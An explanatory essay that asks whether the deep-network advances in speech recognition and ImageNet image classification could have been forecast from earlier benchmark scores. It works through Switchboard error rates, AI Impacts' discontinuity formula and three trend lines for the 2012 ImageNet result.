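# Could the deep-learning breakthroughs in speech and image recognition have been predicted from earlier benchmark trends?

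## What happened in speech and image recognition, and what would count as predicting it?

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into written words, and image classification assigns a label, such as "strawberry", to a photograph. Both problems are old, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, count speech transcription among the earliest goals of computer language processing. Until about 2010, the best systems in each field combined statistical models with measurements that engineers had designed by hand. Between 2009 and 2012, deep neural networks overtook those systems on the standard tests, first in speech and then in images. A deep neural network is a program with several layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on examples sets the weights, so the network learns useful measurements from the data instead of relying on engineers to design them.

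The breakthroughs surprised much of both fields. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Timothy B. Lee recalls a Princeton course in artificial intelligence in autumn 2008 that left him thinking of neural networks as a backwater. Whether a careful reader of the published results could have done better depends a good deal on what they would have had to predict.

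### How the older systems worked

A speech recogniser searches through possible sentences and returns the one that is most probable given the sound, as Maas (2022), in *ASR*, puts it for Stanford students. Write O for the sound and W for a candidate sentence. Bayes' rule then reduces the search to finding the W that maximises

P(O | W) × P(W)

A language model estimates P(W), the probability that someone would say the sentence W. It gives "worth noting" a higher probability than "worth knotting". An acoustic model estimates P(O | W), the probability of hearing the sound O if the speaker said W. The advances of 2009 to 2011 were in the acoustic model.

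Before 2010 the usual acoustic model was the GMM-HMM. Huang, Baker and Reddy describe how it works in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*. Every 10 milliseconds, the program takes a window of about 25 milliseconds of sound and reduces it to a short list of numbers that describe its frequencies. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats each speech sound as a few states in sequence, which lets the recogniser cope with slow and fast talkers. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves, scores how well each window's numbers fit a given state. To find the words spoken, the decoder combines these scores with the language model. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, point out that engineers had shaped the input numbers to suit this arrangement, throwing away whatever they thought irrelevant and keeping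 the rest in a form that Gaussian mixtures could handle.

In image classifiers, too, people designed some parts and the program learned others. The winners of the 2010 ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in labelling photographs with 1,000 categories, started from SIFT and LBP (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). SIFT records the directions in which brightness changes within a small patch, and LBP compares each pixel with its neighbours. A coding step combined the patch descriptions into one long list of numbers per photograph. A support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between classes, then learned from the labels which lists belonged to which category. The 2011 winners used a different coding step but kept the same general design. Adding more labelled photographs did not change how SIFT worked.

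### What a deep neural network does differently

Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and sends the result to the next layer. Training usually begins with random weights. The program compares the network's output with the correct label, works backwards from the last layer to find which weights contributed to the error, and changes each one slightly to reduce it. Over many examples, the early layers come to detect features, which SIFT did in the older systems.

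In image recognition, the networks that succeeded were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. A filter that detects an edge in one corner can therefore detect one anywhere else, and the network needs far fewer weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented AlexNet, the network that changed the field. AlexNet had eight layers of trained weights, five of them convolutional, and it replaced the whole hand-built pipeline. It took in pixel values from images that had only been resized, cropped and had an average subtracted, and it output a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

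In speech the substitution was much smaller. The network took several neighbouring windows of sound and estimated the probability of each HMM state. Since the rest of the recogniser wanted the probability of the sound given the state, researchers divided by the state's frequency in the training data:

P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) / P(state)

Everything else could stay, including the decoder and the language model. This allowed a matched comparison between two recognisers that had the same training data and the same test but differed in the component that scored the sounds.

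A well-informed sceptic in 2008 would also have known that the idea had been tried before. Hinton and colleagues recall that some twenty years earlier, researchers had used networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) to predict HMM states. The networks worked, but they did not beat Gaussian mixtures by enough to replace them.

### How the fields kept score

The usual measure in speech is the word error rate. One lines up the recogniser's output with the words actually spoken, in the way that gives the fewest errors, and computes

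word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

*A Text-to-Text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) contains a made-up example that shows how harsh word error rate can be. The speaker says "some things are worth noting" and the recogniser writes "something worth nothing period". One of the shortest alignments replaces "some" with "something" and "noting" with "nothing", deletes "things" and "are", and adds "period". That is five errors for five spoken words, an error rate of 100%, even though part of the sentence got through. One more stray word would raise it to 120%. Stanford University's *Speech Recognition Introduction* warns students about this and about the measure giving "of" the same weight as a word that carries the meaning.

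The ImageNet challenge used top-5 error. Each photograph has one official label, the program may offer five guesses, and it fails only if none of the five matches. Russakovsky and colleagues explain the leniency with a photograph of a strawberry and an apple whose official label is "strawberry": a program has no means of telling which fruit the annotator had in mind. In symbols, let d be 0 when guess j for image i matches the label and 1 when it does not. Then

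top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where N is the number of test images. Suppose a program labels four photographs. It gets the dog right at the first guess, the strawberry at the second and the banana at the third, and it never mentions the container ship. Its top-5 error is 1/4, or 25%. If only first guesses counted, it would be 75%.

Forecasting from past results requires a benchmark, which is a fixed test set with a fixed scoring rule. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits the ImageNet challenge with making methods directly comparable, because every group trained on the same photographs and was scored on the same held-out test. But the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and 90 more in 2012, so the winning scores from different years come from similar but not identical tests.

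The most important speech benchmark was Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. People pronounce words far more variably in conversation than when they read aloud or dictate, and *Speech Recognition* (2013), a handbook chapter, reports that this raises error rates. Researchers often tried new ideas first on TIMIT, a much smaller collection of sentences read aloud, usually scored on individual speech sounds instead of words.

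### The order of events

- 2009: University of Toronto researchers present a deep network for acoustic modelling, tested on TIMIT, at a workshop of NIPS, the main conference on neural networks.
- 2010: Researchers combine deep networks with the detailed HMM states of full-scale recognisers, a step that Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, dates to this year. The first ImageNet challenge takes place, and a support vector machine wins it.
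- 2011: Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, report a large gain on Switchboard. A support vector machine wins the ImageNet challenge again, with little improvement on the year before.
- October 2012: Alex Krizhevsky presents AlexNet's winning ImageNet result to a crowded room at a computer vision conference in Florence.
- November 2012: Four research groups, at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, publish a joint review of deep networks in speech.

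The order matters when judging what could have been predicted. In January 2012, someone forecasting that year's ImageNet contest could have read the Switchboard paper, while someone forecasting speech results in January 2010 had little more than TIMIT.

### Four different predictions

"The breakthrough was predictable" may mean that a forecaster could have predicted that error would fall sharply, how far it would fall, when it would fall, or which method would reduce it. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to the others.

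The 2009 TIMIT result was a reason to list deep networks among the methods worth watching, but it was a poor guide to how large the later gains would be, and it left their date largely open. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, say that the network did only slightly better than the best single system of the time, a rather different design called the hidden trajectory model. Hinton and colleagues add that gains on TIMIT do not necessarily carry over to large vocabularies and messier recordings.

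Extrapolating the trend from a steady run of past scores gives a figure for next year's error, but no information about which technique will produce it. A forecaster who knew how fast the cost of computation was falling could estimate the year in which a network of a given size would become affordable, but would need separate evidence that the network would then beat a support vector machine.

It is hard to say whether Geoffrey Hinton predicted the breakthroughs. By Lee's account, he never stopped believing that neural networks could outperform other methods, and he was right about that. But enthusiasts had held much the same belief in the 1980s, and the results then fell well short of what they expected. Because Hinton's belief stayed the same for twenty-five years, nobody could have used it to predict when the breakthroughs would come.

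The method also has to be specified with some care. The early speech networks relied on pre-training, which set the weights layer by layer, without labels, before ordinary training began. Pre-training triggered the initial breakthrough, so a forecaster in 2010 could naturally have predicted the success of "pre-trained deep networks". Deng and colleagues report that later work found pre-training unnecessary where labelled data were plentiful. The forecaster would have been right about the family of methods but wrong about why it succeeded, and whether the prediction counts as correct depends on how strictly one reads it.

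People can score a forecast only if it states a quantity, a date and a probability. A hypothetical forecast from the end of 2011 might read, "There is a 15% chance that next year's ImageNet winner will cut the top-5 error by at least a quarter." This specifies the size and date of the improvement but not the method. Adding "and the winner will be a convolutional network" cannot raise the probability, because the longer claim is true only if the shorter one is. Someone who gave the first claim 15% and the second 3% would not have predicted AlexNet in any ordinary sense, but would have been much better prepared for it than someone who gave both almost no chance.

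### Measuring a jump

"Sharply" also needs a definition. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected cases of sudden technological progress, provides one in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate:

size = (new value − last value) / previous yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred, so this one is substantial. The formula also works for error rates, which fall as technology improves, because the change and the yearly rate are then both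 negative.

The answer depends heavily on the previous rate. If the technology had been gaining 20 units a year, the same leap to 800 would come to 10 − 5 = 5 years and would not count. A long standstill before a jump also reduces the answer. If the old rate was 2 units a year, a gain of 200 units after a century without progress comes to 100 − 100 = 0 years. AI Impacts also distinguishes "robust" discontinuities, which depart clearly from an established trend, because a point that misses a line drawn through sparse or erratic data is not very surprising.

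Without a stated definition, people can easily mistake compatible claims for a disagreement. Sarah Constantin, in *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), calls deep learning clearly a discontinuous advance over other algorithms in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds no discontinuity of more than ten years. Both can be true, because a method can be far ahead of its rivals in a field that was already improving quickly. Constantin compares deep learning with other algorithms, while AI Impacts compares a new score with the pace of earlier scores.

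A discontinuity in this sense also differs from a surprise. AI Impacts thinks the *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, was very likely a discontinuity in ship size. Extrapolating from earlier ships would not have predicted it, but Londoners had watched it being built on the Thames for years. Conversely, a result close to the trend can surprise people who never plotted the trend.

### Keeping hindsight out

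Knowing how things turned out affects which evidence looks important. In 2009 the deep network and the hidden trajectory model had nearly the same score on the same test, but the network now looks like a precursor, and hardly anyone outside the field has heard of the other model. Researchers at Microsoft examined the errors of the two systems, found them very different, and took that as a reason to study the network further. An outsider with only the two scores had much weaker grounds for preferring the network.

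Explanations also improve after the event. In a prologue to a reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) write that, twenty years later, it was known that the networks of the 1980s had needed far more labelled data and computation. At the time, many researchers had instead concluded from the same failures that training a deep network from random weights was too hard. Both explanations fitted the results, so a forecaster in 2005 should have given some weight to each.

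The remedy is to run a backtest, which means picking a past date, giving the forecasting method only the information available then, and checking its output against what followed. For a public forecast, a result becomes available when it is published, even if the experiment took place months earlier. Later histories can serve as records of what earlier papers reported, but the backtest should exclude their judgments about what was important. Recollections need more caution than documents. Lee's memory of his 2008 course is good evidence of the mood at the time, but he wrote it down long after AlexNet had shown that mood to be mistaken.

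The method can also introduce hindsight. AI Impacts estimates the earlier rate of progress at each data point using only the points before it, which correctly keeps later data out of the estimate. But its researchers also judged by eye whether each trend was linear or exponential and where it began, and they did this between 2015 and 2019, when they could see the rest of the series. A strict backtest would make those choices using a rule written beforehand.

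## What did the speech benchmarks show before 2011, and how large was the jump?

Most of the public record of conversational speech recognition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which scored different laboratories' recognisers on the same recordings. NIST had been running such tests for years when it began its Rich Transcription series in 2002. Several leading groups also described their systems in published papers, so a forecaster in 2010 could have plotted the benchmark trend from public sources.

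### The record to 2004

Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) quotes a 1995 conference paper that reported an error rate of around 50% on Switchboard, down from around 70% in earlier work. The later figures below come from NIST's tests of telephone speech. The last few tests were part of EARS, a speech programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded from 2002 to 2004.

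| Year | System | Test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | Systems of the time | Switchboard | about 70% |
| 1995 | The 1995 paper's system | Switchboard | about 50% |
| 2002 | Cambridge University | NIST 2002 | 23.9% |
| 2003 | Best system in the evaluation | NIST 2003 | 20.4% |
| 2004 | IBM | NIST 2003 | 16.1% |
| 2004 | BBN and LIMSI | EARS progress set | 13.5% |
| 2004 | SRI, ICSI and the University of Washington | NIST 2004 | 18.3% |

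The figures in the last column come from different sets of recordings, so they don't form a single series. Soltau, Kingsbury and colleagues report in *The IBM 2004 Conversational Telephony System for Rich Transcription* that IBM had the best 2004 results on both the new test and the progress set. BBN's figure is lower than IBM's 16.1% because its recordings were easier.

Comparisons on the same recordings are more reliable, and they show rapid improvement. Between the 2003 and 2004 evaluations, the best error rate on the 2003 test fell by about 21%. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005) report a similar reduction of 22.8% from their own 2003 system. That older system had no time limit, while the new one took about 18 times the length of the recording to process it.

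Part of the gain came from more data. IBM trained every component on 2,100 hours of speech, roughly ten times what it had used before. The rest came from many small refinements. *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW* (Stolcke, Chen and colleagues, 2006) describes a recogniser that transcribed each conversation several times. It made a rough transcript, used that to adjust its acoustic model to the speaker's voice, and then transcribed the conversation again. Two versions with different sound measurements ran side by side and corrected each other, and the program merged their outputs. In one experiment, adding a measurement of whether the vocal cords were vibrating lowered the error from 25.6% to 25.1%.

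This system also contained four neural networks, each with one very wide hidden layer and about eight million weights. They used up to half a second of audio to estimate which speech sound the speaker was making, and the Gaussian mixtures took those estimates as additional inputs. The group first estimated that training on 2,000 hours of audio would take 18 months, but then found shortcuts. Adding the networks reduced the error on the 2004 test from 20.3% to 18.3%. A reader in 2006 could fairly have concluded that neural networks were a useful addition to a strong system, removing about a tenth of its errors, but would not have had enough reason to expect them to replace the Gaussian mixtures.

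### Fortner's obituary for speech recognition

Fortner (2010) declared speech recognition dead in a May 2010 blog essay, *Rest in Peas*. Using NIST's chart of past benchmark results, he argued that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80%, when people could reach 98%. More data and computing power had made no difference, he wrote, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found the situation unchanged in 2006. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and NIST had quietly stopped testing conversational speech after its 2002 test.

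Fortner argued that sound does not carry enough information for speech recognition, even when combined with statistics from enormous amounts of text. He thought a recogniser would have to understand what people meant, and that attempts to teach computers grammar and word meanings had also stalled. He called the approach of the previous two decades a "dead end" and thought its failure also cast doubt on whether artificial intelligence would arrive. Slashdot relayed the argument to programmers in *Rest In Peas*.

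Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, called Fortner's essay poorly informed in a reply published in Speech Technology, *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He said the funding that DARPA cut in 2001 had gone mainly to dialogue systems, and that after the attacks of 11 September the agency started GALE, a large project to interpret speech and text in several languages. An accuracy figure also means little unless the task is specified, since companies that tuned a recogniser to a narrow telephone service got well above 90%. Most of his reply defended speech recognition as an imperfect but useful tool, which does not address the claim about the trend. But he also guessed that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better recipe. The University of Toronto's deep network had appeared at a workshop the year before. Pieraccini's guess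 was too vague to be much of a forecast, since he named no method or date, but it was closer to what happened than Fortner's.

### How much of the plateau was real

Speech recognition was still improving in the first years of the plateau Fortner described. NIST tested it on telephone speech in 2003 and 2004, and the best error rate on the same recordings fell by a fifth between the two tests. IBM achieved that drop partly by adding data, which Fortner said no longer helped. The papers reporting these results were published at least four years before he wrote.

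The chart's telephone curve stops after 2004 because NIST devoted its 2007 and 2009 rounds to English meetings. Meetings are harder to transcribe. In an early round, recognisers did about as well on meetings recorded with headset microphones as on telephone calls, but the error rate was nearly twice as high with a single distant microphone. Anyone who consulted the chart in 2010 would have seen the new, worse meeting scores instead of a continuation of the telephone curve.

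Even so, progress in telephone speech recognition probably did slow. The error rate fell from about 50% in 1995 to 16.1% in 2004, an average drop of 12% a year. At that pace it would have been near 6.7% by 2011, but no result like that appeared. When Hinton and colleagues wanted a strong GMM-HMM system to compare with deep networks in 2012, they took one from the literature that had an error rate of 18.6% on part of the 2003 test. They would presumably have used a far better one if anyone had built it. Fortner therefore misread the first three of the nine years he saw as flat, but the other six look like a real slowdown that public tests were no longer tracking.

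His explanation for the slowdown turned out to be less accurate than his dates. The systems that ended the slowdown were still statistical recognisers that learned from recordings. They used a different component to score the sounds, but had no new way of handling grammar or meaning.

### Moore's forecast from training data

Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, made a more careful extrapolation well before Fortner. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, plotted published error rates for one laboratory's recogniser of broadcast news against the logarithm of the hours of training speech. The points lay close to a straight line. In one set of results, error fell from 26.4% with 8 hours to 21.0% with 140 hours, or a little over four percentage points for each tenfold increase in data.

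Moore then extended the lines. He roughly estimated that a ten-year-old child has heard 10,000 hours of speech, and a recogniser with that much training would still make between 10% and 20% errors. In an earlier version from 2001, *There's No Data Like More Data*, he had put the figure at 12%. Bringing errors close to zero would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours, or between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. The longest extrapolations deserve little trust because the data stop at 140 hours, but Moore needed only the shorter ones to conclude that more data would not be enough and that the field needed a method that changed the slope.

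That is a good conditional forecast of where the existing method would end up and what kind of event would change the outcome, but it leaves out when the event would come and what the new method would be.

Moore also devised a measure called the Human Equivalent Noise Ratio. Listeners hear the test speech with increasing noise until they make as many mistakes as the recogniser, and the speech-to-noise ratio at that point is the recogniser's score. Moore reports in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology* that he has used it to project future performance. The extrapolation from training hours is easier to check than this projection because it ties particular error rates to particular amounts of data.

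### The matched comparison of 2011

Seide and colleagues changed the rate at which error fell, or at least the level it fell from. They trained a GMM-HMM and a deep network on the same 309 hours of Switchboard conversations and gave both the same language model. Each recogniser processed the test speech once, without adapting to the speaker. On the Fisher telephone calls in NIST's 2003 test, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, which the paper gives as a 33% relative reduction. On the Switchboard portion of NIST's 2000 test, Hub5'00, it fell from 23.6% to 16.1%.

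Hinton and colleagues break the gain down by steps, and the order of the steps matters for anyone asking what could have been foreseen. On the Fisher portion:

- A network with one hidden layer scored 29.4%, worse than the Gaussian mixtures.
- Five neighbouring windows of sound on each side brought it to 25.7%.
- Seven hidden layers in place of one, with the same total number of weights, brought it to 19.6%.
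- A better alignment of the training speech with its transcript gave 18.6%, and removing two-thirds of the weights gave 18.5%.

Most of the improvement came from depth. Pre-training, which many people then thought essential, improved the score by less than one percentage point. A researcher who tried the obvious shallow network on this task in 2010 would have got a worse score than the Gaussian mixtures and might reasonably have given up on the approach.

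The same review collects results from other tasks. All figures are word error rates except those for Bing, which are the percentage of sentences with any mistake.

| Task | Hours of training data | GMM-HMM, same data | Deep network | Relative reduction | GMM-HMM, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (2003 test, Fisher portion) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard (Hub5'00) | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
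| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% | |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% | |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | | 12.3% | 23% | 16.0% (far more than 5,870 hours) |

The well-known gain of one third is the largest in the table. The gains were smallest on broadcast news and YouTube, where the GMM-HMM systems already adapted to each speaker. The tasks differ in other ways, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that the better engineers had tuned the old system, the less the network improved on it. A forecaster who expected the 16% gain on Bing to repeat on Switchboard would have predicted half the actual gain, and then applying the Switchboard figure to broadcast news would have given an estimate that was far too high.

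### Against the best published systems

A matched comparison isolates the effect of a method, which is what a researcher choosing between methods wants to know. The jump nearly disappears when measured by the state of the art instead.

The right-hand column of the table shows a GMM-HMM system that used 2,000 hours of training speech, speaker adaptation and several decoding passes. The deep network beat it by 0.1 points on the Fisher portion of the 2003 test and by one point on Hub5'00. IBM's 2004 system looks stronger still, having scored 16.1% on the 2003 test, compared with the network's 18.5% on the Fisher portion seven years later. That comparison is approximate because the two figures don't cover quite the same recordings, but nothing here suggests that the 2011 network set a record for telephone speech.

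The network matched an elaborate system using less than a sixth of the training data and a single pass. In Moore's terms, it got more out of each hour of speech. Someone reading the paper in 2011 could have inferred that a network with 2,000 hours and all the usual refinements would beat every published result. But they could not simply have added the old gains to the new one, because in later experiments several refinements that helped Gaussian mixtures did less for deep networks, which seemed to learn similar adjustments themselves.

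Google's result was better evidence that the advantage would last. Google trained its network on 5,870 hours of speech, and the network made 23% fewer errors than the company's best GMM-based system, which had been trained on much more. By 2013, Seide reported a gain of over 40% on Switchboard against the conventional speaker-independent baseline and called it arguably the largest from any single technology in speech recognition.

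### The jump in years of progress

AI Impacts' formula requires a previous yearly rate of improvement. The error rate fell from about 50% in 1995 to 16.1% in 2004, or about 3.8 points a year. The recordings changed during that period, so this figure is rough.

For the matched comparison no time passes, because the same laboratory tested both systems:

(18.5 − 27.4) / (−3.8) − 0 ≈ 2.3 years

For the 2,000-hour system on Hub5'00, the gain is one point:

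(16.1 − 17.1) / (−3.8) ≈ 0.3 years

Any time between the two results must be subtracted from that 0.3, so the discontinuity is zero or negative. Measured against IBM's 2004 score, it is negative at any assumed rate of progress, because the new error rate is higher than IBM's. If the trend is treated as a constant percentage fall, the matched gain becomes about three years, still well under the ten that AI Impacts calls substantial.

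The choice of rate could change the first answer. If errors had been falling by less than 0.9 points a year, the matched gain of 8.9 points would be worth ten years or more. If progress had stopped, as Fortner's flat line implies, the calculation would give no finite number of years for any improvement. The telephone record between 2004 and 2011 is too thin to settle what the recent rate was. The matched calculation is also somewhat artificial, because its starting point of 27.4% was a deliberately simple baseline that nobody in 2011 would have called the best available. Its result of two or three years therefore measures how much one component contributed and is little guide to how far the best systems advanced.

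### From 2011 to the parity claims

The large fall in the best published scores came afterwards. According to Moore's timeline of the field, Google and IBM announced an error rate of 8% on conversational speech in May 2015. In October 2016, Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* reported an error rate of 5.8% on the Switchboard portion of Hub5'00, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. On the harder portion, which consists of calls between friends and relatives, the system's error rate was 11.0% and the transcribers' was 11.3%.

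The error rate fell from 16.1% in 2011 to 5.8% in 2016, an average relative decline of 18% a year, compared with 12% a year between 1995 and 2004. In percentage points, the earlier decline was faster, at about 3.8 a year compared with 2.1. Whether the decline after 2011 was the fastest the field had seen therefore depends on the scale, but it was faster than in the years just before 2011 on either scale.

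Better networks account for only part of this improvement. The 16.1% error rate came from a single recogniser trained on 309 hours of speech, while Microsoft combined several kinds of network. A closer comparison is a 2016 paper, quoted by Language Log, in which one much deeper convolutional network trained on 262 hours of Switchboard speech scored 11.8% on Hub5'00 after the first stage of its training. That is a fall of about 27% in five years on slightly less data, compared with Microsoft's total fall of 64% over the same period. Larger training sets, stronger language models and the old practice of merging several systems presumably account for much of the difference.

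The two simplest forecasts from the 2004 record would have been that the error rate would stay at 16.1%, or that it would keep falling by 12% a year, to 6.7% in 2011 and about 3.6% in 2016. For 2011, the first forecast was almost exactly right and the second was far too low. By 2016, the best system had an error rate of 5.8%, much closer to the second forecast. Changes of test set make all of these numbers less comparable, but the pattern is too large for that to explain. After a pause of about seven years, deep networks brought the error rate most of the way back to its earlier trend.

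In January 2016 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said that machines would match people within three years. Microsoft claimed parity nine months later, and Huang wrote in a comment under the Language Log post that he had not believed it possible that year.

The strength of Microsoft's 2016 claim to human parity depends on the error rate assumed for people. IBM reported an error rate of 5.5% in 2017, down from 6.9% a year earlier, but Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy* gives IBM's figure for human listeners as 5.1%. By that standard, Microsoft had not reached parity in 2016. It then cut its error rate by about 12%, from 5.8% to about 5.1%. Neither company was close to Fortner's figure of 98% accuracy for people.

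*Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) also criticises the test, which consists of 40 telephone conversations from 2000 between native speakers of English, mostly American, with a separate microphone for each person and little background noise. Recognisers fell much further behind people when the speech was noisy. Some of their mistakes also mattered more than a count of wrong words would show. Microsoft's system, for example, often confused "uh", used to fill a pause, with "uh-huh", used to encourage the other person to go on. The systems with the best scores relied on networks that had to wait for the end of a sentence before transcribing it, or on combinations of models too expensive to run in a product. A forecast of the Switchboard error rate would therefore have needed quite different dates from a forecast of when people could rely on a machine to transcribe a conversation.

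## Would a trend line drawn in 2011 have predicted the 2012 ImageNet result?

Someone forecasting the October 2012 ImageNet challenge had two winning scores, because the contest had run only twice, whereas a speech forecaster in 2010 had about fifteen years of test scores. ImageNet posted overviews of the results on 16 September 2010 and 27 November 2011, so a backtest that starts in December 2011, about ten months before AlexNet appeared, can use both scores.

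### The winning scores

| Contest | Winner | Method | Winner's top-5 error | Next best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | SIFT and LBP, support vector machine | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Fisher vectors, support vector machine | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | AlexNet, a convolutional network | 16.4% | 26.2% |

The 2011 winners encoded each photograph as a Fisher vector, which records how its patches differ from a Gaussian mixture fitted to patches from many photographs.

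Russakovsky and colleagues collected the scores for all three years, and their figures match ImageNet's official results for 2010 and 2012. The Toronto team also entered a version of AlexNet trained on extra photographs, which scored 15.3%. The version trained without them scored 16.4%, which is the fairer figure for a trend because the earlier winners used only the photographs that the organisers supplied.

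AlexNet's lead was too large to be explained by a lucky choice of test images. Russakovsky and colleagues drew random samples from the 2012 test photographs at least 20,000 times and rescored the entries on each sample. The resulting 99.9% confidence intervals for the error rate were 16.04% to 16.80% for AlexNet and 25.71% to 26.65% for the runner-up.

### Three lines through two points

Any two points lie on a straight line, so two scores cannot show whether progress is really linear. A forecaster has to assume something about the shape of the trend, and three assumptions are reasonable:

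- The error falls by the same number of percentage points each year. It fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, so the forecast for 2012 is 25.8 − 2.4 = 23.4%.
- The error falls by the same proportion each year, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The forecast is 25.8 × (25.8 / 28.2) = 23.6%.
- The number of photographs per mistake rises by the same amount each year. This number is the reciprocal of the error. It was 3.55 in 2010 and 3.88 in 2011, so the forecast is 4.21, or an error of 23.8%.

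AI Impacts prefers the logarithm and the reciprocal because it expects cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% to be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The choice hardly matters for a forecast one year ahead. All three forecasts are at least seven percentage points too high, and seven points is about three times the previous year's improvement.

The choice of line matters a great deal over longer periods. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) uses 5.1%, the error of the better of two trained annotators, as its standard for skilled people. Extended from 2011, the three lines reach 5.1% in about 2020, 2029 and 2059, but programs reached it in 2015. Nobody in 2011 had measured the annotators' error, but a forecaster who asked when programs would reach 5% would have got almost the same three dates.

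### What happened to the older methods

The extrapolations were also wrong about the methods that had produced the trend. In 2012, eight entries from three teams used Fisher vectors and had error rates between 26.2% and 27.3%. Without the Toronto team, the winning error would have risen slightly, from 25.8% in 2011 to 26.2%. The best forecast for a contest without that team would have been no change, as it was for telephone speech in 2011.

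Part of this standstill probably came from the test getting harder. Before the 2011 contest the organisers removed categories such as "New Zealand beach", which have no clear outline to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog, which are hard to tell apart.

Two teams' reports allow a rough estimate of the effect. Xerox, now working with the French institute INRIA, reported that its new training procedure did about 2% better than the previous year's on the validation photographs, a separate set used to check programs during development. But its official error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%. The University of Amsterdam reported an error about 8% lower than its 2011 system's on the validation photographs, but its official error fell by less than 5%, from 31.0% to 29.6%. If both teams meant relative improvements, the 2012 test was one to two percentage points harder.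 On an unchanged test, the older methods would have improved a little, but by less than the trend implied, and AlexNet would have beaten the trend by slightly more.

A winning score also depends on who enters. The 2010 winners did not return in 2011, when only four teams took part, so the 2.4-point improvement compares one group's system with another's. Individual teams moved much faster:

| Team | 2010 | 2011 | Straight-line forecast for 2012 | Actual 2012 |
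|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox | 33.6% | 25.8% | 18.0% | 27.1% |
| University of Tokyo | 44.6% | 36.0% | 27.4% | 26.2% |

Extending Tokyo's earlier scores predicts its 2012 score to within about one point, but the same method is off by nine points for Xerox. Xerox's line comes within two points of AlexNet's score, but a forecaster in 2011 would have had no good reason to use it to predict the winner's score. Teams that start far behind can improve quickly by adopting techniques that others have already shown to work, which the leader can't do.

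The contest's early results also gave no sign that neural networks would do well. A 2010 entry from the Harbin Institute of Technology used a neural network to compress hand-designed features. ImageNet's results list its error as 98.8%, compared with the 99.5% expected from choosing five categories at random. The entry did not test a network that learns from pixels, and no other entry in the first two contests did either.

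### How large was the jump?

For the raw error, AI Impacts' formula gives

(16.4 − 25.8) / (−2.4) − 1 ≈ 2.9 years

The same calculation gives 4.1 years on the logarithmic scale and 5.7 years for the reciprocal. AI Impacts rounds the three results to 3, 4 and 6 years. All are below its ten-year threshold, so it finds no substantial discontinuity. Using AlexNet's 15.3% score instead gives 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years, which are also below the threshold.

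The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on the 2011 winner's score. The table shows how the answer would change if that score were one percentage point better or worse and the 2010 and 2012 scores stayed the same.

| 2011 winning error | Jump, raw error | Jump, logarithm | Jump, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
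| 26.8% | 6.4 years | 8.6 years | 11.8 years |

The size of AlexNet's jump depends heavily on the 2011 score, which came from a contest AlexNet did not enter. On the raw-error scale, the jump is 2.9 years, but it would be 1.5 years if the 2011 score had been one point better and 6.4 if it had been one point worse. The worse score would lower the earlier rate of improvement from 2.4 points a year to 1.4, so the same later improvement would represent many more years of progress. On the reciprocal scale, a 2011 score one point worse would be enough to make AlexNet a substantial discontinuity.

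The organisers had just changed nearly a third of the categories, which could easily have shifted the error by one percentage point. If Xerox had not entered, the best 2011 score would have been Amsterdam's 31.0%, which is worse than the 2010 winner's, so there would have been no rate of improvement to project forward.

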